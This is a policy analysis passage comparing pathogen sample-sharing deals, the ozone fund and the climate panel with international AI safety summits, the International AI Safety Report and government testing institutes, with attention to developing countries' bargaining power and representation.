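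In January 2007 Indonesia stopped sending virus samples. At a meeting of the WHO's Executive Board that month, Thailand's Suwit Wibulpolprasert predicted that in a pandemic rich countries would use the viruses to make vaccines, and "they survive and we die". Bahrain's delegate proposed reserving a share of pandemic vaccine for each region according to its population. Meanwhile, Indonesia prepared an agreement with Baxter, an American vaccine company, which suggests it wanted a better deal for its viruses as well as a fairer system. Baxter denied that the agreement would stop Indonesia from sharing viruses with others.

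*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) examines whether Indonesia had a duty to share virus samples. No treaty covered the influenza network. New international health rules, which took effect in June 2007, required governments to give the WHO "public health information" about dangerous outbreaks. The United States argued that this included virus samples. Indonesia replied that information means facts, not physical samples. It also relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over genetic resources in their territory.

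Fidler finds Indonesia's position legally plausible but doubts that virus samples are comparable to biodiversity. Countries protect rare plants and benefit from them, whereas everyone wants to get rid of H5N1. He also points out that withholding samples endangered global surveillance of the disease. Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer if the virus had started to spread easily between people and scientists had noticed too late.

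Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples forced negotiations. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, make vaccines, but this did not end the dispute. In May the World Health Assembly, where every WHO member has a vote, asked the WHO to work out fairer terms for sharing viruses and vaccines. Indonesia sent some samples again that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, although the main disagreement remained.

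The 2009 swine flu pandemic showed that the fear about vaccines was realistic. Rich countries had reserved most of the supply in advance. Even the United States had to wait for some of its order, because Australia required its manufacturer to supply Australians first.

### What influenza companies now owe

In 2011 the World Health Assembly unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which puts sharing viruses and sharing benefits on an equal footing. The framework is a resolution, as WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes, so it does not bind governments as a treaty would. It relies on contracts with companies instead.

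A company that wants a potential pandemic virus from the network must first sign a contract with the WHO. Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from the WHO's model contract, *SMTA 2*. One option is to donate about 10% of their vaccine output during a pandemic, and another is to reserve about 10% for the WHO to buy at affordable prices, though the WHO may agree to anything from 5% to 20%. A company that chose both at 10% and produced 100 million doses would donate 10 million and reserve another 10 million for the WHO to buy. Other options include supplying antiviral drugs and licensing manufacturers in developing countries to make the product.

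Companies that use the network also pay for it in ordinary years. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* puts their total payment at $28 million a year. WHO spends part of this on laboratories, disease surveillance and drug regulators in developing countries, and keeps part for use in a pandemic.

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that companies have paid $350 million, equal to twelve and a half full annual payments. The money has supported 86 countries. WHO has also signed more than 100 contracts, which secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

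These are real but modest gains for governments that used to get nothing. Even if the WHO had divided the whole $350 million equally among the 86 countries, each would have received about $4 million over fifteen years. If manufacturers made four billion doses in the next influenza pandemic, 11% would be 440 million, while developing countries have more than six billion people. Huvos (2026), who heads the framework's secretariat at the WHO, calls its funds limited in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*.

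The vaccine promises are also untested, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009 and the framework did not apply to Covid-19. A contract binds the company, but the government of the country where it makes the vaccine could still block exports, as Australia's did. The WHO's figures count money and contracts, so they do not show whether these have led governments to send samples sooner.

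### The missing annex to the Pandemic Agreement

After Covid-19, WHO members tried to extend the bargain to other pathogens, and in May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement. Under Article 12, in a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its vaccines, treatments and tests to the WHO and reserve up to another 10% at affordable prices (Munoz Tellez, 2025).

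The members could not agree on who would count as a participating manufacturer or when its obligations would begin. They left both questions to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and the agreement cannot take effect without it. Talks on the annex began in July 2025. In May 2026 the members extended the deadline by a year and required the negotiators to also produce legally binding contracts with the WHO, according to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*.

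African governments have proposed that countries and regions keep the samples and genetic data in their own institutions. A manufacturer would have to accept binding terms before it got access to either. The European Union wants to build on existing laboratories and databases, with different terms for different users. Its plan also includes binding contracts, but the EU objects to imposing every obligation from the earliest stage of research because it says this would slow scientists, burden small companies and drive users to get their data elsewhere.

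The EU's chief negotiator has criticised the developing countries' "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied in September 2026 that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). This is a good reply, because rich countries want a firm duty to share pathogens quickly and so cannot easily object when others want an equally firm duty to share vaccines.

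But developing countries now have less to withhold than Indonesia had in 2007. When Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days, without a sample. James Love, who campaigns for access to medicines, argued in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that control over pathogens gives no reliable leverage, because companies can get the same pathogen from another country or source. It may also be impossible to prove which sequence a company used.

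Pakistan's delegate rejected this reasoning at the talks in November, saying that finding a sequence somewhere "is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That is true in the first weeks of an outbreak, when speed matters most and a single country may have all the samples, but less true a few months later, when the pathogen has reached laboratories everywhere.

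Love would instead have governments let a company sell a pandemic vaccine only if it shared part of its output. This avoids having to trace viruses, but moves bargaining power to countries with large markets. If Malawi refused to authorize a vaccine during a pandemic, the manufacturer would lose little and Malawians would go without. The plan would work only if the EU and other rich markets imposed the condition on behalf of poorer countries.

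The latest round, the ninth, ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement. Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds will follow from January to March, and the members aim to finish by May 2027. According to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), they have yet to decide whether the new system should cover influenza or leave it to the 2011 framework. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. The contracts could still bind American manufacturers that chose to sign them, but the US government would have no duty to allow vaccine exports.

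### Why the ozone promise was firmer

| | Ozone fund | Influenza framework | Pandemic annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developing countries could withhold | Membership, and limits on their future use of CFCs | Virus samples | Samples and genetic sequences |
| Who pays | Governments of rich countries | Companies that use the WHO network | Manufacturers that take part |
| How binding the promise is | Treaty duty to meet agreed costs | Resolution for governments, contracts for companies | Not settled |
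| What happens if the payer defaults | Members may not start proceedings against a recipient that has given notice while they consider its case | The WHO can pursue the company under its contract | Not settled |
| What it has delivered | More than $3.0 billion by 2015, and a near-complete phase-out | $350 million and 11% of future vaccine output | Nothing yet |

A country that is phasing out a chemical can slow down if the money stops. India and China could withhold their cooperation for years because each new factory was a separate decision. But once a laboratory in Atlanta has a virus sample, Indonesia cannot take it back, and a published sequence is available to everyone permanently. A country that shares a virus therefore needs a signed contract beforehand, which helps explain why developing countries care so much about contracts in the current talks.

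Some former Soviet countries fell behind on their payments to the ozone fund, and other members had no good way to make them pay. The fund had many donors and could survive a few defaults, but the vaccine supply in an influenza pandemic might depend on a handful of companies and the governments that host them.

In both cases, smaller countries benefited from hard bargaining by large ones. Mozambique, which could not have threatened the ozone layer, could still apply to the fund because the London amendment covered developing countries as a group. If India and China had settled for private deals, as Indonesia may have been tempted to do with Baxter, smaller countries would probably have received much less.

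### What developing countries could withhold over AI

An AI safety body could promise training and computing power in return for cooperation, much as the ozone fund promised new equipment. One objection is that few developing countries have anything the leading AI developers need, since American and Chinese companies can get chips, engineers and money without help from Kenya or Peru. If so, any benefits would be gifts, and donors could stop giving when their priorities changed.

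Data is often the first answer, because AI companies want text, speech and medical records from people who are poorly represented in their existing data. But much of the text is already on the internet, where companies have copied it, and a government cannot recall it, just as Indonesia could not recall the sequences it put in a public database in 2006. Hospital records and new recordings of speech are easier to control. Brazil's experience with its laws on genetic resources suggests that legal control is not enough by itself. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* links Brazil's stronger bargaining position to its own capacity for research and drug production. Likewise, a country that can use its data at home can more easily refuse a bad offer.

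Minerals give Global South governments less leverage over AI than they seem to. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, and Indonesia attracted large investments in smelters after it banned nickel ore exports in 2020, but both metals matter far more for batteries and steel than for AI chips. China's limits on rare earth exports alarmed chip makers in 2025 because China also refines most of the world's supply. A country that only mines the ore has much less leverage. Malaysia may be better placed, since its factories assemble and test a substantial share of the world's chips.

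Access to markets gives more leverage, at least to large countries. Love's argument about vaccines applies here with fewer drawbacks. India could require AI companies to share safety information or support local laboratories before they sell to its banks and hospitals, and companies would be reluctant to give up so many customers. Delaying a chatbot also does less harm than refusing a vaccine in a pandemic. Smaller countries would have to act through a regional bloc, and their rules on sales would not stop people from downloading some models for free.

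Reports of accidents and misuse are the closest AI equivalent to virus samples. If criminals in Lagos found a new way to use a model for bank fraud, Nigerian investigators might see the evidence first, and an AI safety body would want it quickly. Developers would not always need Nigeria's help, because they can often study their own records of how people use a model. But they have no such records when someone runs a downloaded copy on a private computer, so a local report could be the only warning.

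Withholding such a report would raise the same moral problem as withholding H5N1 samples. The next victims might be Nigeria's own citizens or people in countries that had done Nigeria no harm. A better arrangement would settle the terms before anything went wrong. Developers could pay an annual fee to receive reports from a shared network, as companies that make influenza products do for virus samples, and the money could train investigators in the countries that supply the reports.

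The G77's votes matter if the leading AI countries want broad agreement. Its members make up more than two-thirds of the UN, enough to pass any General Assembly resolution if they vote together. A resolution cannot make a company in California comply, but the G77 can withhold the support that a small group of countries would need to call its rules global. That support has some value to governments that hope others will follow those rules.

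A treaty that caps training runs, like the proposed one on superintelligence, could make each country's participation valuable, because a developer might look for a country outside the treaty with cheap electricity and room for a data centre. As with CFCs, members would have to worry about what outsiders might do later, and more countries could do it as AI became cheaper. Brazil or Indonesia could therefore reasonably ask to be paid for joining.

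The treaty's members might choose pressure instead. The ozone treaty combined money for members with trade restrictions on everyone else. An AI treaty could offer no money and deny chips to outsiders, a penalty that Belfield's plan also includes. Outsiders would find this harder to withstand than the ban on trade in CFCs, because India and China could make CFCs themselves. Developing countries would therefore bargain best before such controls were in place. They would also do best bargaining together, since the largest of them have the most to withhold and the smallest have the most to lose from separate deals.

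## The climate panel and the question of whose science counts

India and China could withhold their cooperation on CFCs, and Indonesia could withhold its virus samples. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), each of the 195 member governments can withhold its consent to a sentence in a report. The panel, founded in 1988, reviews published climate research for governments but does no research of its own, and its reports are not binding. That makes it the closest older counterpart to an AI body that only assesses evidence, and the AI safety report that followed Britain's 2023 summit was modeled on it.

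### How governments and scientists divide the work

A full assessment consists mainly of three long reports, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to cut emissions (mitigation). Governments first agree on the outline of each report. Governments and observer organizations then nominate authors, and the panel's bureau, a group of experts elected by governments, chooses among them. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the bureau picked 664 experts from 3,771 nominees, according to the IPCC (2025).

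The panel's authors work unpaid. They draft the chapters, send them to outside experts and later to governments, and answer the comments. Government delegates then meet to approve a short summary for policymakers line by line, and a sentence passes only if no government blocks it. The authors attend to defend their draft, and they can refuse wording that the chapters don't support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

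The second assessment, in 1995, illustrates this division. In one chapter, economists valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Developing countries objected strongly. Governments eventually approved a summary stating that there was no consensus on how to value lives across countries, but the economists kept their figures in the chapter. In 2014 the draft mitigation summary included graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments cut the graphs, but the authors kept the underlying material in the full report.

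Approval gives governments a stake in findings they might otherwise dismiss as foreign. A minister who calls a finding a Western invention has to explain why her own delegation accepted it. The Friends World Committee for Consultation (2025), a Quaker organization that observes the panel's meetings, calls this "a line of accountability". That accountability can be weak. In October 2018 governments approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, but two months later Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

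### Early distrust in India and Brazil

Few developing countries took part in the panel at first. Milind Kandlikar and Ambuj Sagar reported in 1999 that India's small community of climate researchers depended on foreign money and often worked on foreign research priorities. Frank Biermann, who studied Indian experts at about the same time, found that global assessments had little influence on them, partly because so few Indians had helped write the assessments.

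A dispute over methane shows why Indians were suspicious. An American estimate from 1990 put emissions from India's rice fields at about 38 million tonnes a year, based on measurements made elsewhere. Indian scientists then measured their own fields and arrived at about 4 million tonnes. Because methane is a powerful greenhouse gas, the higher figure made India look like a much larger polluter than it was. India could correct the error because it had the scientists and instruments, and a right to object to the wording of a summary would not have been enough.

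Myanna Lahsen found that including Brazilian authors did not win the Brazilian government's trust either. The government so distrusted the scientists who took part that it chose the reviewers of the drafts itself. Many of Brazil's climate scientists had studied abroad, and officials could see them as members of a foreign community despite their nationality.

These studies are more than twenty years old and cover two large countries with confident foreign ministries. Officials in Malawi or Laos may have seen the panel differently.

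### More authors, but how much influence?

The panel responded partly by recruiting more widely. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023), published by the climate news site Carbon Brief, counted authors by where they worked. Institutions in the Global South supplied 11% of authors in the first assessment, published in 1990, and 38% in the sixth, which ended in 2023. The share has reached 42% in the seventh, according to *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025).

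Other ways of counting give higher figures for the seventh assessment. Half the authors are citizens of countries in the Global South, but some of them work in Europe or North America. The panel's own figure of 51% also includes authors from countries "with economies in transition", a UN category that covers much of the former Soviet bloc. Africa supplies about 70 authors by any of these measures, a modest number given that 59 work in the United Kingdom alone. South America has about 80 and Europe more than 200.

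The country where an author works may matter more than her nationality. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) found that authors of the 2022 mitigation summary accepted a government's comments on drafts more often when someone writing that section worked in its country. The resulting changes were substantial. Countries with many scientists on the panel therefore have an advantage before the line-by-line session begins. Kenya has the same right as Britain to object to a sentence, but someone working in Britain is more likely to have helped write it.

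Crippa and Bayer don't think governments pressure authors directly, because authors employed by governments showed no extra favour to their own government. They suspect career incentives, since governments hand out appointments and research money. But the evidence for favouritism is a correlation, and an experiment in their survey of 225 IPCC authors found no such effect when they varied the commenting government at random. A more innocent explanation is that officials and scientists in the same country read the same research, so local authors are more likely to find an official's comment sensible.

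The hierarchy among authors also favours richer countries. Each chapter usually has two coordinating lead authors, one of them from a developing country, but authors have said in interviews that the one from the developed country tends to run the chapter. The developed-country lead often has a research assistant, while the other may not. According to the panel's own figures, developing countries supplied 28% of authors but only 13% of expert reviewers from the second assessment to the fifth.

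Training narrows the range of views further. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* traced the careers of the people who wrote the fifth assessment's mitigation report and found that American and British institutions dominated their training. Corbera notes in *Who writes international climate change reports?* that they formally represented a much more diverse set of countries. He suspects the problem is structural and that the panel can't fix it, because it doesn't run universities.

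The panel also cannot assess research that nobody has published. According to Carbon Brief's *Guest post*, 99.95% of the works cited in the sixth assessment's physical science report are in English. An additional author from Senegal can bring local knowledge to a chapter, but she must still support each claim with literature that mostly comes from elsewhere, and her university may not be able to afford the journals. In an IPCC survey that Tandon cites, only 65% of respondents agreed that people from developing countries were able to contribute fully.

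### Do the scenarios assume continued inequality?

The mitigation reports rely on scenarios that model how population, economies, energy use and emissions might develop over the century. Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman, researchers in India, analysed 556 scenarios from the sixth assessment. They found that in these scenarios, average incomes in sub-Saharan Africa and most of Asia would still be below the world average in 2050, and rich regions would still consume more energy per person. In their view, the scenarios meet climate targets partly by keeping poor countries relatively poor.

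Modellers reply that they use their models to find the cheapest places to cut emissions, not to decide who should pay. If avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $20 at a coal plant in India and $60 at one in Germany, the Indian plant closes first in the model, but Germany could still pay for it. Modellers also point out that they generally assume faster growth in poorer regions.

Critics and modellers can both be right about the same scenario. Suppose that income per person starts at $5,000 in a poor region and grows by 4% a year, while in a rich region it starts at $50,000 and grows by 1% a year. After thirty years the two incomes are about $16,000 and $67,000. The rich region's income has fallen from ten times the poor region's to about four times, but the gap in dollars has grown from $45,000 to about $51,000.

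The modellers' point about payment describes the models fairly, but it offers little reassurance without transfers far larger than any that rich countries have made so far. A finance minister in Delhi who expects no such money will read the scenario as a plan for India to close its plants at its own expense. Governments did get an acknowledgement of the problem into the 2022 summary, which states that most of the scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity.

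The dispute also shows how little the choice of authors can change. The panel assesses scenarios that research teams submit, and the best-known models come from a few institutes, mostly in rich countries. Two of these institutes, in Laxenburg near Vienna and in Potsdam, rank third and fourth in Tandon's 2023 count of institutions by number of IPCC authors. A team in Nairobi would need years of funding to build a rival model. An AI assessment that drew authors from everywhere could easily have the same problem if it relied on tests designed in California, London and Beijing.

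### The fight over the timetable

The panel finished its first assessment 21 months after its opening meeting, with about 100 authors, most of them from rich countries. Recent assessments have taken six to seven years, partly because participation is wider and partly because there is far more research to review.

The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and governments still haven't agreed when to publish its three main reports. In every earlier cycle they settled this within two years, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff shows. The dates matter because members of the Paris climate agreement will review their collective progress in the 2028 global stocktake. Many rich countries want all three reports by then, and so do the least developed countries and small island states, according to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. India,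 China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have resisted that deadline.

Both camps say they are defending developing countries. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya on the panel, has argued that the faster schedule "does not provide adequate time for developing countries to conduct research" and publish it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa reported that a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries were delaying science that could save lives.

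Kari De Pryck, who studies the panel at the University of Geneva, sees both obstruction and legitimate concerns about inclusion. That seems right. Researchers in poorer countries face more obstacles to publication, and a small ministry will struggle to review several long drafts at once. But the research institute Climate Analytics (2025) says the faster schedule would give the assessment about six and a half years, similar to the time taken for the last two. In October 2025 the scientists leading the reports offered longer review periods, and governments still didn't agree. Saudi Arabia, a major oil exporter, also has an interest in keeping a report on cutting emissions out of the stocktake.

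*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes the four schedules still under consideration after the Addis Ababa meeting. Two would complete all three reports by October 2028. The slowest, which draws on submissions from India and Saudi Arabia, would delay the impacts report until April 2029 and the mitigation report until July.

The dispute then spread to the budget, because a spending plan for 2027 favours one schedule or another. Without a budget, the panel would have had to stop some of its work in January. Governments agreed a partial budget at an online session in early December and postponed the decision on the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part in the online session. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief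 that fewer than ten managed to join (*Q&A*, 2026).

In-person meetings are also difficult for small delegations. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the panel's meetings, some members with limited resources stayed away in March 2026 because the timetable was not on the provisional agenda, and the others discussed it without them.

### What governments' control buys

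Government approval of the panel's summaries did not create trust by itself. Indian and Brazilian experts were very suspicious of the panel in the 1990s, when governments were already approving the summaries. Since then, both countries have gained more climate scientists and more authors on the panel. India now complains that the schedule leaves its scientists too little time to contribute. That objection concerns the terms of taking part, which suggests that India accepts the panel as the right body for the job, although remaining a member also lets India slow the work down.

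The loss of independence is limited because governments can weaken the summary without changing the chapters. Few ministers read the chapters, however, so a finding cut from the summary may have little effect on policy.

Approving a summary takes a week or two at the end of a cycle that lasts years, so it doesn't explain most of the delay. The present deadlock arose because the panel also needs consensus on its calendar and budget, which lets a few governments hold up a report without disputing anything in it. Another panel could let governments approve the findings but set publication dates in advance or by majority vote.

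AI changes too fast for a report every six years. The UN's scientific panel on AI publishes annually and keeps governments at a greater distance than the climate panel does. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by a former negotiator for the G77, warns that scientists completely isolated from governments may produce findings that policymakers consider irrelevant. The climate panel's history suggests that an AI panel could reduce this risk without line-by-line approval if it let governments help choose the questions and paid for researchers in developing countries to produce their own evidence. This would cost more than adding authors from those countries, but it would not slow down each report.

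## The AI summits, the safety report and the network of testing institutes

The British government invited 30 countries to the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, whereas the climate panel is open to every member of the UN. The summit led to a series of further summits, a scientific report and a network of government testing institutes, all outside the UN. Developing countries now sign the summit declarations in large numbers, but they have written little of the report and hold only two of the network's ten places.

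### From "catastrophic" harm to "impact"

Eleven of the 28 countries represented at Bletchley belonged to the G77: Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. All 28, including China and the United States, agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, but promised no money for this.

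At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the hosts divided the guests into two groups. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day (Australia's Department of Industry, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Singapore was the only G77 member in the leaders' group, which also agreed the testing network's founding text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024). Ten G77 members signed the ministers' statement about "severe risks", but Brazil and China, which had both been at Bletchley, are not listed as signatories in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

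France and India co-hosted the Paris summit in February 2025. Fifty-eight countries signed its statement, but the United States and Britain did not, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. The signatories put wider access to AI first and called for less market concentration, according to the text in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were among nine founders of a platform to support public-interest AI projects with data, computing power and finance.

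India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first summit in a developing country. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that both the United States and China endorsed the summit's declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed late, bringing the total to 91 countries and organizations, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

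| Statement | Countries that signed | G77 members among them | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 11 | Misuse and loss of control of the most capable models |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 | 1 | Cooperation on safety, including the science of testing |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 10 | Severe risks from the most capable models |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | 15 | Access, sustainability and market concentration |
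| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 | 40 | Access, skills, growth and voluntary measures |

These counts leave out the EU and other organizations and do not include China in the G77. Published lists for Paris differ slightly, and the G77 figure comes from Digital Watch's version.

The number of G77 signatories nearly quadrupled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but their share of all signatories rose only from 39% to 45%, because many more European countries signed too. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists only twelve African countries. It omits Nigeria, which signed at all three earlier summits, and South Africa, which signed in Paris.

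The New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety". In a short passage on "secure and trusted AI", the signatories recognized the importance of voluntary measures led by industry but did not mention catastrophic harm.

The summits' focus moved away from safety as more developing countries took part, but rich countries did at least as much to cause the shift. US Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month, and the American government dropped "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, by the Centre for Communication Governance in India, warns that moves away from safety and towards innovation could have repercussions for developing countries, where bias and low digital literacy persist.

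None of these declarations binds a government, so signing one is weak evidence that it accepts the summits' authority. A government's absence is just as hard to interpret. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and colleagues for the youth advocacy group Encode, suggests three reasons why a government might miss a summit: it wasn't invited, it lacked the staff to contribute, or it found too little on the agenda that concerned it. A government that wasn't invited may resent the summits, while one that found the agenda irrelevant may have no opinion of them.

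### Who writes the safety report

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead the scientific report that followed Bletchley. It also agreed to provide the secretariat until the report had a suitable long-term international home, according to the UK Government (2025). When Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the latest edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was still running the secretariat with Bengio's institute in Montreal.

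Governments take part through an advisory panel. Each of the 30 nations that Britain invited to Bletchley can nominate a member, as can the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report*. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated someone, including all eleven G77 members invited to Bletchley but not the United States. Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, which together have more than 500 million people, have no nominee because Britain did not invite them in 2023.

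Panel members, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a full draft, and the writers use these comments "where appropriate". Bengio's team has full discretion over the text, so the countries do not control it. The Kenyan nominee, for example, cannot block a sentence, whereas a Kenyan delegate to the climate panel can. This discretion makes an annual report feasible, but it also means the choice of writers matters more than the choice of nominees.

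Most of the 33 writers of the 2026 edition work in the United States or Britain. One works for Concordia AI, an organization in Beijing, and two are independent. None of the others works for an institution in Africa, Latin America or a developing country in Asia. Among the 24 senior advisers, two work at universities in Brazil and Chile and two at Tsinghua University in Beijing. By comparison, 42% of the current climate assessment's authors work in the Global South. Workplace is a crude measure, since an Indian researcher at Princeton counts as American. The outside reviewers were more varied than the writers, and included the African Centre for Technology Studies and Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan language technology company.

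For the new edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable AI systems. The report still covers unreliable systems, jobs and human autonomy, but it leaves broader concerns to others, such as the UN's scientific panel. A small team that has to keep up with AI has good reason to narrow its work, but some of the dropped subjects matter a great deal to critics in developing countries.

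India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the forewords and tied AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's AI programme, said in New Delhi that identifying risks was "not sufficient" without tools to address them. Neither official disputed the science, but Singh argued that a list of dangers is of limited use to a government that cannot test for them.

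### Kenya's place in the testing network

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the testing network at the Seoul summit. Kenya had not signed the network's founding statement, but in September 2024 Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that it would be the last initial member, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy had signed the statement but were represented only through the EU's seat. Kenya's admission made the network look less like a club of rich countries, but it was announced by the United States and gave other African governments no rule they could use to apply.

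When the network first met in November 2024, its members planned to work together on research, testing and guidance, and to share information and tools with countries "at all levels of development", according to the mission statement on the Canadian industry ministry's website (ISED, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). By July 2026 the network still had the same ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. India, Brazil and Nigeria were not members.

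In December 2025 the members changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name describes the network's work on methods fairly well and also suited an American administration that disliked the word "safety".

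Members also publish their own advice. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, not just the models inside them. France's institute has advised evaluators with little money to first work out which decision a test should inform, then start with simple tests. That advice would suit a small agency in Nairobi, but AISI mentions no similar contribution from Kenya.

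The American member intends to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026). Every government pursues its interests in such a group, but Kenya has fewer specialists to do so. Another member announced Kenya's admission to the network.

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, told the New Delhi summit that Kenya was the network's only Global South member, according to Digital Watch's summary. By the usual definition he was wrong, since *NAM and G77*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes Singapore as "an active member of the G77". Okolo (2025) also left Singapore out in *A new writing series*, calling India the first "Global Majority" country to launch an AI safety institute, in January 2025, although Singapore already had one. Both were probably thinking of countries' circumstances more than UN blocs. Singapore is one of the richest countries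 per person, so the governments of Zambia or Bangladesh would learn more from Kenya's experience of membership.

That experience has been modest so far. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) credits Kenya with joining the network and setting up a scheme to supervise new AI applications, but argues that it still needs the technical capacity to test imported systems independently. Orembo sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy. Kenya has too few experts to participate fully in the network, as is the case for some members of the nuclear agency's Board.

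### Which risks should count?

Orembo's main complaint is that the institutes measure the wrong things, or too few of them. She separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses it and where. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons may still do harm in Nairobi if a bank uses it for credit scoring and it turns down street traders because they have no payslips. A laboratory test would not reveal this problem because it comes from how the bank uses the model, not from any change in the model.

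Weak institutions make such harms worse. A company that discloses a failure may face a lawsuit or a fine in a country with active courts, regulators and newspapers, but it may face no consequences where the data protection office has no budget. Orembo argues that many safety proposals assume working institutions and may fail without them.

Language is another problem. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a chatbot for pregnant women in Malawi. A woman whose waters have broken needs to go to a clinic, but her message in a local language may translate literally into English as "I have thrown away water", and a model that relies on the translation could miss the emergency. Okolo adds that common tests of AI models depend heavily on American law, history and culture. She suggests also using local exams, such as Brazil's national high school exam.

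Defenders of a narrower agenda can reply that catastrophes would reach poor countries too. Adan gives the example of software for designing biological weapons. A virus engineered with such software could spread to Malawi from anywhere, and Malawi has far fewer intensive care beds than Britain. The virus could also infect people who don't use AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

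Okolo objected in early 2025 that safety discussions had focused too much on "speculative existential risks". At least one severe risk has since become a practical concern. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A broad agenda may leave nobody responsible for this risk. None of the New Delhi declaration's seven themes deals with weapons.

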